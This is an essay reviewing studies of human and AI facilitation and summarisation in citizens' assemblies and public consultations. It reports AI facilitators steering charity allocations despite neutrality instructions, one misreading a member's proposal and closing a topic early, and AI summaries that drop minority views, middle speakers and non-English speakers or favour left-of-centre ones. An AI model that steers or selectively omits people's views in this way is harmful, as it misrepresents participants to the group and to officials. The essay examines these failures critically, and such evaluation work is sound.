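The moderators also argued their case openly. Students may have followed their lead or found their arguments convincing, and the experiment can't separate the two. It therefore shows that open advocacy works, but it doesn't show that a facilitator can silently steer a group.

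A second part of the experiment is more relevant to silent influence. In some randomly chosen groups, everyone had to have a chance to speak before anyone could speak twice. In the vote on papers, this rule raised support for the less popular option by 17 points, nearly as much as a moderator did by arguing for it, even though the rule had nothing to do with coursework. Spada and Vreeland suggest that the rule protected the minority. If so, it improved the members' own discussion rather than steering it. In the vote on exams, the effect was about half as large and could have been due to chance, so the finding needs to be replicated.

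Facilitators outside a classroom might have more influence or less. Undergraduates may be easier to persuade than older people, and may have regarded the graduate students as experts. But they also understood the question well, and their moderators complained that the script paralysed them. Real facilitators have far more freedom. At meetings of the participatory budgeting council in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where residents help decide how the city spends money, Spada saw moderators interrupt, shout and warn people that their projects would get no funding if they criticised the city government.

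### Leaders with views of their own

In *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) studied a national consultation on economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe, a small African island state. Randomly selected civil society leaders and public officials led the discussion groups, and some led more than one. According to Spada and Vreeland, differences between leaders accounted for over a third of the variation in the groups' conclusions.

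Opinions also moved towards the leaders' own preferences. This evidence is less secure, because the researchers recorded those preferences a week after the discussions, by which time the leaders might have adopted their groups' views. Spada and Vreeland consider that unlikely, since the leaders would have to be both very influential and very easily influenced. Even if it did happen, it would not affect the finding about variation, which depends on who led each group, not on the leaders' stated preferences.

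Most citizens' assemblies use trained facilitators with no personal stake in the result, so the findings from Yale and São Tomé may overstate their influence. A Deliberative Poll on natural gas in Tanzania tested facilitators whose instructions were much closer to an assembly's. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned these facilitators to groups of about fifteen. The facilitators were to encourage people to speak, keep their own opinions to themselves and not seek a consensus.

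The researchers found no link between the facilitators' initial policy views and how their groups' opinions moved. They also asked the facilitators afterwards what their groups had thought, compared the answers with the members' survey responses, and found that the facilitators had not distorted their accounts towards their own preferences. This is encouraging for assemblies where a person reports back from each table.

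However, the Tanzanian groups did not have to write a joint text. In an assembly, the facilitator may help a table settle on wording, which gives the facilitator more chances to influence the result. The test would also have detected only facilitators pulling people towards their own opinions, not habits unrelated to those opinions, such as closing topics too early. This matters for AI because a language model may have a strong tendency to restate or summarise in a particular way without having anything like a view on gas policy.

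One such habit could be a preference for agreement. Spada and Vreeland note that people in laboratory discussions without moderators often become more extreme, while those in Deliberative Polls do not. They suggest that professional moderators, many of them trained in conflict resolution, may be unintentionally discouraging polarisation. That's reasonable, but the American climate groups also moved closer together without a human moderator. The briefing materials and expert panels could explain the difference just as well.

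Spada and Vreeland also describe a study in which Farrar and colleagues compared active moderators with passive ones. Neither kind expressed opinions, and the researchers found no robust difference in participants' final opinions. Together with the Tanzanian result, this suggests that human facilitators who follow instructions to be neutral don't usually change people's opinions much. Another reason to insist on neutrality is that participants are more likely to consider the procedure fair when moderators are neutral, as Pierce, Neeley and Budziak found in a study Spada and Vreeland cite. But participants notice when a moderator gives an opinion more easily than when a choice of question has changed the discussion. A group may therefore rate a facilitator as fair even when that facilitator has influenced it considerably.

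### AI facilitators and real money

Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, tested AI facilitators with groups deciding how to divide 7,200 US dollars among nine charities. They put online volunteers into groups of three, and each group went through three rounds, with three different charities in each. Members privately divided a budget, discussed it in a text chat for five minutes, then privately divided it again. Groups that ended in closer agreement had more say over the final payout, which gave members a reason to compromise.

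In the larger of two experiments, each of 225 groups did one round with no facilitator and two rounds with different AI facilitators. One facilitator mainly summarised. The other had instructions to look for six common problems, including uneven participation and agreement without reasons, and to write only when it detected one. A smaller experiment, with 68 groups, compared three models that had only a one-sentence instruction to help the group agree on an exact split. The two experiments had 879 participants in total, although a few people took part twice. All the models were small, fast models from 2025, so newer ones might behave differently.

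To measure consensus, Parisi and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement within a group (Dₒ) with the disagreement expected by chance (Dₑ):

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Agreement was scored on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 25 is no better than chance. Discussion raised the average score by 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summariser and 26.4 with the facilitator that looked for problems. The differences between these figures could be due to chance. Facilitators also had little room to improve agreement, because members finished in perfect agreement in at least half of the rounds without a facilitator.

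Participants nevertheless tended to prefer the rounds with a facilitator. They liked having their positions summarised and being asked for their reasons, and many wrote that the facilitator had made sure everyone was heard. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", because members' shares of the conversation were about as unequal with a facilitator as without one. The variance in the number of turns within a group was 2.2 without a facilitator, 2.4 with the summariser and 2.1 with the facilitator that looked for problems. The latter chose to invite quiet members to speak 251 times over 225 discussions, although not every choice led to a message, and it made little difference to who spoke.

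Counting turns is a crude way to measure inclusion. If you speak once and the facilitator restates your point so that the others respond to it, you may be better included than someone who speaks five times and gets no reply. But participants' own ratings also show no benefit from facilitators. On a five-point scale, they rated how far they had felt heard and understood at 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with a human or AI facilitator. The researchers also write that participants trusted the process more with AI facilitation, but they list no survey question about trust, and satisfaction was the same in all three conditions. Participants do seem to have preferred having a facilitator, but the claim that they felt more included rests on the comments they wrote to explain that preference.

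The AI facilitators also wrote a lot. The summariser wrote an average of 186 words per discussion, compared with 128 for the three members combined. In the smaller experiment, GPT-5 mini wrote almost six times as much as its groups.

### Where the money went

Groups divided the money differently when they had a facilitator, although their level of agreement hardly changed. They gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less of the budget with the facilitator that looked for problems than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summariser. Parisi and colleagues call this "algorithmic steering". Neither facilitator was told to favour any charity, and both were told to stay neutral.

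They suggest that the facilitator's restating was the cause. When a facilitator repeats one member's unusual split, the split becomes an anchor that pulls later suggestions towards it. Repetition may also make an odd idea seem more respectable. In one discussion in the smaller experiment, the first member proposed giving 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to a charity for orphans. Another had given the animal charities 50% each. The facilitator restated both splits, and nine seconds later the first member offered to move to 50–50. The facilitator then asked whether everyone was comfortable with giving the orphans nothing. Once all three had agreed, it declared a unanimous decision, with more than two minutes left.

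It's unclear whether the facilitator caused that result. The facilitator repeated the extreme proposal, turned it into a yes-or-no question and closed the topic early. But all three members had already said they preferred animals, and the facilitator did ask whether anyone wanted to argue for the orphans. The group might well have made the same decision without a facilitator.

A simple mistake can have a larger effect. In another discussion, the facilitator, GPT-5 mini, kept averaging the members' proposals. One member first gave 40% each to children and to aid for Sudan, and 20% to rainforests, and later typed "40-40-20", then added that the 20 was for the rainforest. The facilitator, whose own list began with the rainforest, counted this as 40% for rainforests and 20% for Sudan. Its last suggestion was 21% for rainforests and 45% for Sudan. If it had read the message as the member apparently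 intended, the figures would have been 14% and 52%. The chat closed four seconds later, so nobody had time to object, though members could still ignore the suggestion when they made their private decisions.

The evidence for steering comes from 18 comparisons, covering nine charities and two facilitators, so one or two might look significant by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the fall for the Global Fund for Women, which is too clear. However, the researchers compared the final allocations with one another, not with what members had wanted before the discussion. If people in the rounds without a facilitator already liked this charity more, it would seem to lose money under both facilitators even if neither steered the discussion.

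The anchoring explanation is weaker still, because it rests on transcripts and word counts, and no one varied whether the facilitator repeated numbers. If restating numbers were the main cause, the summariser should have produced the larger shift, but the facilitator that mostly asked questions did. Shifts were also larger for charities on which groups without a facilitator had disagreed more. This is consistent with anchoring, but averages also vary more by chance when the underlying numbers are more spread out.

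Parisi and colleagues describe the steering analysis as exploratory, meaning they had not designed the experiment to test for steering. They also note that five-minute chats allow little depth and that they had no human facilitators for comparison. A human summariser might have shifted the money just as far. Still, an AI facilitator with neutral instructions can probably change a decision without changing how much people agree, so organisers should check both the decision and the level of agreement.

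### A task with a right answer

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, found a much larger benefit from AI facilitation. They used a hidden-profile task, in which groups often fail because members don't share what they know. Groups of three had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. The researchers had rated each candidate as average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, such as teaching or publications, and defined the best candidate as the one with the most exceptional ratings.

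All three members could see four of the attributes, and each also had private information about two more. The exceptional ratings were spread like this:

| Exceptional ratings | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible to everyone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Known only to member 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Known only to member 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Known only to member 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 |

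Each member combines the first row with their own, so at first member 1 favours A, member 2 favours B and member 3 favours C. A is the right answer, but nobody can be sure of it until the members pool their information. Groups tend to pool information badly because they spend their time discussing what everyone already knows.

The researchers randomly assigned 138 groups to have no facilitator, an AI facilitator that wrote to the whole group, or one that wrote to each member privately. The AI facilitator could summarise the discussion to help members keep track of the facts, nudge someone who had gone quiet, or play devil's advocate by making a case for another candidate when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly.

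Software checked the chat for new messages every ten seconds. When it found one, a language model scored each of the three interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful it would be at that moment. If the highest score was above 70, the model wrote a message of that type. The software then checked the chat again, and if anyone had posted in the meantime, it discarded the message and started over. The researchers chose the threshold of 70 after pilot conversations, so that the facilitator would neither interrupt constantly nor leave silent members alone. A human facilitator makes the same judgement by instinct, whereas the model produces a score that somebody can inspect, although the group never sees it.

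With either kind of AI facilitator, 56.5% of groups voted unanimously for the right candidate, compared with 32.6% of groups without a facilitator. The facilitator didn't know the candidates' ratings, so it could not simply lead people to the answer. Members of groups that shared a facilitator also revealed more private facts about the best candidate, 2.3 on average compared with 1.7.

Because a group only counted as correct if all three members agreed, a facilitator could raise the score by improving the members' judgement or by making them more likely to agree. Córdova and colleagues report that unanimity itself became much more common. The odds ratios they give imply the following numbers, out of 46 groups in each condition:

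| | No facilitator | Private AI facilitator | Shared AI facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous for the best candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous for another candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Not unanimous | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Among the groups that agreed, the share that was right hardly changed: 65% without a facilitator, 70% with a private one and 68% with a shared one. The facilitators mostly turned split groups into unanimous ones. Facilitation produced 14 or 15 more unanimous groups, with 11 more that were right and three or four more that were wrong. That is far better than guessing, which would be right one time in three.

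Better information can't fully explain the gain either. All three members ended up with enough facts to identify the best candidate in 15 groups without a facilitator, 12 with a private one and 19 with a shared one. In 11 of the facilitated groups, no member had enough facts to do so, but six of those groups chose the best candidate anyway, some probably by luck. The benefit of facilitation might have been smaller if the groups had decided by majority vote, as most assemblies do, because some of the 23 split groups without a facilitator may have had a majority for the best candidate.

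The facilitator also had an advantage that no one would have in an assembly, because its instructions for the shared version listed which subjects each member had private information about, though not the ratings. It could therefore prompt the person who knew about teaching to talk about teaching.

As in the charity experiment, members' shares of the words were about as equal with a facilitator nudging them as without one, although they were fairly equal to begin with. Members rated the shared facilitator more highly than the private one on seven of eight questions, and some complained that a private facilitator told each member different things. That complaint would have some merit in an assembly, because members can't challenge advice to others that they never see.

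### When there is no right answer

The hiring task lacks most of what makes public decisions difficult. All three members want the same outcome, since each earns a bonus if the group unanimously picks the best candidate, and the rules define "best". They disagree only because they have seen different facts, so pooling those facts removes any reason to disagree.

Members of the Irish assembly split 38 to 39 on cannabis after months of hearing the same witnesses. Some may have misunderstood the options, but others presumably cared more about personal freedom or about the risk to teenagers. More information won't necessarily lead such people to agree, but it may help them see exactly why they disagree.

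A devil's advocate in the hiring task can choose between only two rival candidates, and the researchers can check afterwards whether the group was right to listen. In a debate about assisted dying, there are dozens of possible objections. A facilitator that raises the danger of pressure on disabled people will steer the discussion differently from one that raises the suffering of people denied help, and there is no known correct answer to show which direction was better. Greater unanimity is also harder to count as an improvement, because it might mean that a minority with good reasons has given in.

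Most questions that reach an assembly combine facts and values. Evidence can largely answer whether drug consumption rooms reduce deaths, but not whether the state should provide a place to take heroin. Facilitation like that in the hiring experiment seems most promising for the factual parts, where members may have useful knowledge that they haven't mentioned. Córdova and colleagues accept that whether their facilitator would help with questions of value is still open.

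The charity task comes closer to a conflict of values, since no allocation is correct and people disagree over whether to help children or forests. But its participants had little at stake and were mostly happy to compromise, whereas an assembly on abortion would include people who don't want to compromise.

### Comparing human and AI influence

It's tempting to line up the results and conclude that human moderators, who shifted votes by 20 points, are more dangerous than AI ones, which shifted money by 5.5. The numbers measure different things:

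| Setting | What differed between groups | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Coursework at Yale | Human moderator argued for an option or stayed neutral | Votes shifted by 14 to 20 points, less where few opponents were left |
| Consultation in São Tomé | Which person led the group | Leaders accounted for over a third of the variation |
| Gas policy in Tanzania | Unspoken views of a neutral human facilitator | No detectable effect on opinions |
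| Charity budgets online | Neutral AI facilitator or none | One charity's share fell by up to 5.5 points |
| Hiring task online | AI facilitator or none | Correct unanimous votes rose by 24 points |

The Yale moderators were trying to persuade people, while any influence the AI facilitators had was accidental. A language model instructed to argue for one charity might have moved far more money. The Yale researchers also measured their effect against a neutral human moderator, while the AI experiments used groups with no facilitator as the baseline. The Yale figures therefore exclude any influence that neutral humans have just by running a discussion, but the AI figures include the equivalent influence.

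Votes and budgets also respond differently to the same change of opinion. Suppose 20 members out of 100 lean towards an option by 51 to 49, and a facilitator moves each of them two points towards the other side. If the group votes, 20 votes change, but if it divides a budget according to the members' average preference, the result moves by only 0.4 points. The São Tomé result is a share of variation, which can't be converted into a change in votes or budgets without knowing how much the groups differed.

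Human facilitators can move a vote when they openly take sides, but the Tanzanian evidence suggests that telling them to stay neutral can largely keep their opinions from affecting the group. That may not be enough for AI facilitators, because both in the charity task were told to stay neutral and the allocations still changed. This is only one exploratory result, but it is a good reason not to treat an instruction to be neutral as proof of neutrality.

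Some safeguards for human facilitators also work poorly with AI. Spada and Vreeland recommend finding out moderators' preferences in advance, pairing those with opposing views and assigning moderators to groups at random, so that their biases partly cancel out. Random assignment achieves nothing if the same model runs every table. Their other main suggestion, warning participants that a moderator can influence them, would work equally well with an AI.

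A fair comparison of human and AI facilitators would need both to run the same discussion under the same instructions. According to Córdova and colleagues, Alsobay and others ran a similar test and found no significant difference between a language model and participants asked to act as facilitators, though those participants were not professionals. An assembly could improve on that test by randomly assigning its tables to trained facilitators or to an AI for one session on a question that divides its members. Recording everyone's views before and after would show whether opinions at the AI tables had moved in a different direction from those at the human-led tables, even if both groups reached the same level of agreement.

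## What AI summaries keep and what they leave out

A facilitator's restatement affects the next few minutes of a conversation, and members who dislike it can object. A written summary lasts longer and reaches more people. In an assembly with many tables, each member hears only one table's discussion, so members rely on the summary when they vote, and officials rely on it when they act later. If the summary leaves out a reason, readers can't tell that anyone gave it.

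The UK government has already used its AI tool, Consult, to group more than 50,000 responses to a water industry review by theme. The review informed the decision to abolish the regulator, Ofwat. Horton (2025), in *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days*, reports that the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, after which experts spent 22 hours checking it. This was a public consultation, open to anyone, rather than an assembly, but the task is much the same. Consultations have also produced some of the most direct comparisons of AI with human analysts.

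*How Much Can AI Understand?* (2026), a study of AI support for group discussions, contrasts a tool that lightly condenses a discussion with one that keeps only the points it identifies as important. The second tool cuts more, so it does more of the interpreting itself.

### How human teams do it

In a human-run assembly, someone has to group the notes from all the tables, merge similar proposals and word the result, as the secretariat did in Ireland. At the European Union's citizens' panels, the organisers pool the groups' proposals into the list everyone votes on. If one table asks for "more treatment places" and another for "treatment on demand", whoever merges them decides whether members vote on funding or on a right to treatment.

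Social researchers use a more systematic method called coding. According to the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), analysts read a sample of responses, attach short labels to passages and group the labels into a list of themes. They then mark which themes each remaining response mentions. Deciding what counts as a theme takes the most judgement, and analysts usually settle the list together. In the studies it reviewed, the department found no example of human teams making separate lists from the same material and comparing them, so it's hard to say how much two competent teams' lists would differ.

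The department's guidance recommends drawing up the list from 100 to 200 responses. If one person in 50 mentions a point, a random sample of 100 responses will miss it 13% of the time (0.98 to the power of 100). If one person in 200 mentions it, even a sample of 200 will miss it 37% of the time. AI has an advantage here because it can process every response from the start.

### The steps of an AI pipeline

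Earlier software mostly avoided summarising free text. On Polis, an online platform, participants vote on short statements written by others, and the software groups people who vote alike. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) notes that such platforms already group people this way in real time, and that the difficulty is preserving minority perspectives. In 2023, Small and colleagues examined what language models could add to Polis, and researchers have since cited their work when describing the risk that models over-represent the majority.

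A language model can work directly on what people say or write, usually in several steps. Each step can introduce its own errors.

| Step | What the software does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Turns recordings into text | Mishears a word or credits the wrong speaker |
| Extraction | Picks out the claims people made | Omits a claim, invents one, or favours claims by their place in the text |
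| Grouping | Merges similar claims into themes | Merges reasons that are really different |
| Drafting | Writes the themes up as prose | Makes a lopsided split sound even, or a real split sound like agreement |
| Checking | Shows the result to people for correction | People accept what they see |

If the software transcribes a member's "I can't support this" as "I can support this", even a perfect summary of the transcript will be wrong. Consult and the transport department's tool, CAT, both start from written responses, so their test results don't cover transcription errors.

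CAT's designers tried to guard against several of the other problems. Language models extract themes several times, working through the responses in batches that are shuffled each time so that no response is always in the same place. Another set of prompts merges duplicate themes. Staff then read a random sample of responses and add, remove or reword themes. Finally, a vote across several model runs determines which themes each response mentions.

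### One hundred people in five sentences

Even a pipeline that made no errors would need a rule for what to include. Suppose 100 people comment on a plan to open a drug consumption room, each giving one reason, and the summary can have only five sentences. Of the 88 in favour, 50 say it would prevent deaths, 25 expect fewer needles in the park and 13 expect lower ambulance costs. Of the 12 against, six say the site is too close to a school, four would rather spend the money on treatment, and two point out that it is next door to a hostel for people recovering from addiction.

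| Rule | Summary |
|---|---|
| Proportional coverage | The main argument was that the room would prevent deaths. Staff could treat an overdose at once. Several people had lost a relative. Others expected fewer needles in the park. Some thought ambulance costs would fall. |
| Every distinct reason | Supporters thought the room would prevent deaths. They also expected fewer needles and lower ambulance costs. Some people said the site was too close to a school. Others preferred to spend the money on treatment. Others worried about residents of the recovery hostel next door. |
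| Most common reasons | Many people thought the room would prevent deaths. Others expected fewer needles in the park. Some thought ambulance costs would fall. Some said the site was too close to a school. A few preferred to spend the money on treatment. |

Every sentence in the table could be accurate, yet a reader of the first summary would not know that anyone objected. Asking for proportional coverage does not guarantee that the opponents appear, because the result depends on whether the summariser divides the sentences by reason or by side. Each sentence stands for 20 people. Dividing by reason gives 2.5 sentences to the 50 people worried about deaths, 1.25 to the 25 worried about needles, 0.65 to the 13 worried about ambulances, and no more than 0.3 to any objection. After rounding, the supporters get all five sentences. Dividing by side gives the supporters 4.4 sentences and the opponents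 0.6, which rounds to four and one.

The second summary has the opposite fault, because three of its five sentences describe the views of 12 people. Adding "88 for, 12 against" would mostly fix that. The third leaves out the recovery hostel. Only two people mentioned it, but it might be the best reason to choose another site.

The choice of rule also affects which AI method looks best. In *WARP*, Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested ways of selecting reviews and forum posts for a model to summarise. One method matched the overall mix of opinion, while another selected for variety. The first led by 8 percentage points when a panel of language models judged whether the summaries reflected how common each view was, but the two did about equally well when the panel judged only whether all the viewpoints appeared.

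Organisers can at least make the rule explicit. In Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, the researchers separate the decision about what a group thinks from the writing. They worked with film reviews, turning each one into a list of opinions such as "plot good, pacing bad". Software then considers every possible overall verdict ω, measures its distance d from each reviewer's list K, and chooses the verdict with the lowest combined distance:

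D(ω) = f(d(ω, K₁), …, d(ω, Kₙ))

The method combines the opinions before a language model writes the verdict. When the researchers had the language model combine the opinions itself, a few strong models such as GPT-5 handled disagreement reasonably well, but others did much worse. Combining the opinions first made the results more consistent across models.

A steadier result isn't necessarily fairer, because somebody has to choose f. If 88 people are for the consumption room and 12 are against, adding up the distances gives a total of 12 for the verdict "for" and 88 for "against". The lower total wins, so the dissent disappears. If f is the largest single distance instead, the two verdicts tie. Aghaebe and colleagues average tied verdicts, which here would give "mixed", as if opinion were evenly divided. The advantage of a formula is that members can see and argue about it before anyone applies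 it.

### Three thousand opinions and 18 models

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced DeliberationBank, a dataset for measuring how well AI summaries represent people. The researchers asked ten questions, each to a different group of 300 people in the United States, and collected 3,000 written opinions. Half the questions had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and the rest were open, such as how to improve tipping.

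Five language models summarised batches of these opinions, producing 750 summaries. The researchers then recruited 4,500 more people, six for each summary. They first wrote down their own opinion on the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on four scales:

- representativeness, or how far it reflected their own perspective
- informativeness, or how much useful information it gave
- neutrality, or how balanced it was
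- policy approval, or whether they would want policymakers to use it.

They also compared it with a second summary on the same scales.

Paying people to rate every summary from 18 models would have been very expensive, so the researchers trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to predict the ratings. On ratings not used in training, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's answers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The best general-purpose model reached only about 0.20. DeliberationJudge still accounts for only roughly a quarter of the variation in people's ratings, so its score for any one person and summary is a rough guess. Averages over thousands of scores are more reliable, provided that its errors don't all go in the same direction.

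The 18 models averaged between 0.55 and 0.62 on the judge's 0-to-1 scale. A human rating of 3 converts to 0.5 on that scale and a rating of 4 to 0.625, so the highest average was close to "slightly good". Scores improved as the models received more opinions, then levelled off at about 100.

The researchers examined minority views in two ways. For a question on tariffs and another on how AI had changed people's lives, they collected 1,000 new opinions each and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. Every model was worse at representing people who said yes, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content, whether or not the people who gave them thought so. Across all ten questions, these opinions scored 0.036 lower on average than the rest. The gap was only 0.001 for randomly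 chosen groups of the same size, so group size does not explain the larger gap.

On the original five-point scale, a gap of 0.036 is about 0.3 points and a gap of 0.08 is about 0.6 points. The larger gap is about equal to the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models.

It is less clear whether this is unfair. A short summary that follows proportional coverage has to represent unusual opinions less well. The judge may also be less accurate on unusual opinions because it learned mostly from ordinary ones. The researchers also had no human-written summaries to compare, and people might have left out just as much. The average gap for unusual opinions ranged only from 0.031 to 0.040 across the models, which suggests that a better model from that generation would have done little to close it.

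When the researchers gave two models up to 1,000 comments, an opinion's place in the list made no consistent difference to how well the summary represented it. The study's introduction nevertheless includes order bias among its findings.

### Speakers lost in the middle

Parliamentary debates gave a different result. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) used five models to summarise 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Another model then reconstructed each speech from the summary alone, and the researchers compared the reconstruction with the original. If much of the speech was missing, the summary had left the speaker out. If the reconstruction contained claims with no basis in the speech, the summary had misreported the speaker.

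Ordinary measures of text similarity would have missed some of the worst mistakes. In a made-up debate about spending on doughnuts, a summary that swapped the supporter's and the opponent's positions scored 0.72 on a standard measure, while an accurate paraphrase scored only 0.62. Scoring speaker by speaker reversed the ranking, with 0.56 for the paraphrase and 0.50 for the swapped summary.

Most of the models neglected people who spoke in the middle of a debate. Telling them to give all speakers equal attention made no difference to this. Summarising in stages did. In the most elaborate version, the model first summarised each speech under headings such as position, argument and proposal. It then summarised all the positions together, all the arguments together and so on, before writing the final text. The researchers' regression coefficients imply the following average accuracy scores for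 summaries written in one go and in stages:

| | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 → 0.38 | 0.17 → 0.26 | 0.22 → 0.28 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 → 0.44 | 0.42 → 0.47 | 0.40 → 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.08 → 0.15 | 0.19 → 0.13 |

Staging partly shifts attention from some speakers to others. It made Claude Sonnet 4 somewhat less accurate on the opening speakers and more accurate on those in the middle. GPT-5 had the least order bias without staging, so newer models may need it less.

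Two other gaps remained. With the Claude models, people who spoke languages other than English fared worse, even when the models worked from the parliament's official English translations. That should worry organisers of multilingual assemblies like the one in Esch-sur-Alzette. Most models also included more of what left-of-centre speakers said. They left other speakers out rather than misreporting them, so checking each sentence for accuracy would not have revealed the bias. In the small model Phi-4, this bias became measurable only after staging had reduced the order bias.

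The two studies may have found different effects of order because they measured different things. In DeliberationBank, a summary can represent someone whose comment the model skipped, as long as another person made the same point. Cunningham and colleagues required the summary to credit each speaker by name. An assembly's report rarely needs to record who mentioned overdose deaths, since dozens of people did. But if only one member mentions the recovery hostel, in the middle of a long afternoon, order bias could leave the point out of the summary.

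### AI compared with human analysts

The Department for Transport tested CAT against people who had analysed the same material separately. Across 11 questions and 9,100 responses, CAT found 124 of the 165 themes that people had found, or 75%. The share ranged from 57% to 85% by question. Only half of CAT's themes matched a human one. The rest could be inventions, trivial points or things the people had missed, and the test could not show which.

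In live consultations, staff corrected a list of themes that CAT had produced, and the original list contained 90% of the final themes. The department's improvements to the tool may explain part of this higher figure, but people also tend to keep what they are given. The 75% figure is therefore a better guide to how far the tool and human analysts agree when they work independently.

The same problem affects a much larger test of Consult. In Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed the themes Consult chose for 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability benefits. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of responses, whereas two reviewers gave identical themes for only 65%. The incubator, the government team that built Consult, concludes that people agree with the tool more than with each other. But all the reviewers saw Consult's choices first. Two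 people who each make a few different changes to the same draft can easily end up further from each other than from the draft. The result suggests that few of Consult's choices were so clearly wrong that both reviewers made the same correction, but it doesn't show that Consult would match people who started from scratch.

When reviewers did make changes, they added themes 19,047 times and removed them 6,498 times, so by their standards Consult's main fault was leaving themes out. The incubator also found that the corrections had little effect on the ranking of themes, but it excluded themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses. In the consumption room example, that cutoff would exclude both the treatment argument and the recovery hostel.

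A newer model did well on an easier task. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), a researcher read 200 student comments about AI study aids and found six themes. GPT-6 Astra, working from all the comments, also found six, and the combined list had seven. The researcher and the model agreed on 95.9% of decisions about which themes applied to 200 of the comments. Such percentages overstate agreement because most themes are absent from most comments, which is easy to agree on. CAT's 93% agreement with people in the separate test becomes 0.71 on a scale that corrects for chance.

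These comparisons all concern finding and labelling themes. They don't show whether a person or a model would write the fairer paragraph about those themes.

### Catching what is missing

One remedy is to link every sentence of a summary to the contributions behind it. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) describes civic reports that cite residents' stories. Many of the 21 community members interviewed were happy for AI to tag and group the stories but wanted people to make the final decisions on analysis and wording.

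Links help readers catch inventions and misreporting, but not omissions. Thakur and colleagues give the example of a hotel where 60% of guests are satisfied and 40% complain about noise. A glowing summary could link every sentence to a real review without mentioning the noise. To find omissions, organisers have to start from each contribution and look for the sentence that covers it. Consult's reviewers did something similar. They could mark a response as "none of the above" if it made a real point that no theme covered, and they did so for 4.5% of responses. The incubator considers this reassuring, though it amounts to roughly 3,000 responses.

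*An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies* (2025) used language models to map the suggestions in an in-person assembly's transcripts and to reconstruct how each member's views developed. Organisers could use the same approach to list suggestions that came up at a table but never reached the final vote.

Members can also correct a summary while they are still in the room. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a Dutch tool that records small groups on their own phones, transcribes the conversations and produces an analysis that participants can challenge on the spot. The company reports almost 3,000 projects, including support for a citizens' assembly in Luxembourg, which shows demand for the tool but not its accuracy. Correction in the room would also partly address DemocracyNext's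 objection to machine summaries presented as "what you said". Practitioners compare such summaries to a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their work.

In the Consult results, reviewers took a median of 19 seconds per response and mostly left the draft unchanged, which is a reason for caution about this kind of checking. Members might check a summary of their own words more carefully, but a dissenter would have to object in front of people who have just heard what the group supposedly thinks. Organisers could ask members to write down their main reason before they see the draft, as DeliberationBank's raters did, and then to check privately whether the draft includes it.

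A minority report goes further, because it lets dissenters write their own account alongside the main text. It protects people who know they are in the minority. In DeliberationBank, though, the people who felt their view was unusual and the people whose views were unusual overlapped by less than 10%. One person who felt out of step had written that it was too early to judge the tariffs, a view many others shared. Another made the rare argument that tariffs would help restart conversations about race, but didn't regard it as a minority view.

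Volunteers writing a minority report would probably miss that second kind of opinion. CAT keeps a separate list for it, called "golden insights", of points that only a few people made but that could matter for policy. In the live consultations, staff had 749 of these at the end alongside 480 main themes, and CAT had suggested 90% of them. Staff were again correcting a list they had already seen, so the figure is little help in estimating how many rare points both they and the tool missed. But because the list is separate, the recovery hostel, which two people mentioned, doesn't have to compete for space with overdose deaths, which 50 mentioned.

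## Drafting a statement the group can endorse

A summary only records what people said, but members endorse a group statement, and officials may treat it as the group's position. In the Irish assembly, the secretariat drafted the text and the members amended it. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 5,734 people in the UK in which the Habermas Machine drafted the statements. The experiments took place in 2023 and used language models that are now several generations old, so current models can probably write better statements. The design still matters because critics and developers keep referring to it.

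### From private opinions to a joint text

Group members never talk to each other or read each other's opinions. Mediators call this caucus mediation, in which the mediator meets each person separately and then proposes something that everyone might accept. Groups usually had five members and spent about 15 minutes on each question.

1. Each member has five minutes to write an opinion in private, usually with reasons. The average opinion was 65 words long.
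2. A language model writes 16 candidate statements based on the opinions.
3. A smaller model reads each member's opinion and predicts how that member would rank the candidates.
4. The software counts the predicted rankings as votes and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to produce several statements for the members to compare.
5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the same counting rule picks a winner.
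6. Each member writes a private critique of the winner. The system then repeats steps 2 to 5, taking the critiques into account.
7. The members choose between the winning first version and the winning revised version.

The researchers trained both models on data from 2,473 earlier participants. The writing model learned from statements that people had rated highly. The predicting model learned from people's rankings to give each statement a score, r, for each member. The difference between two scores gives the probability that the member prefers statement i to statement j:

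P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

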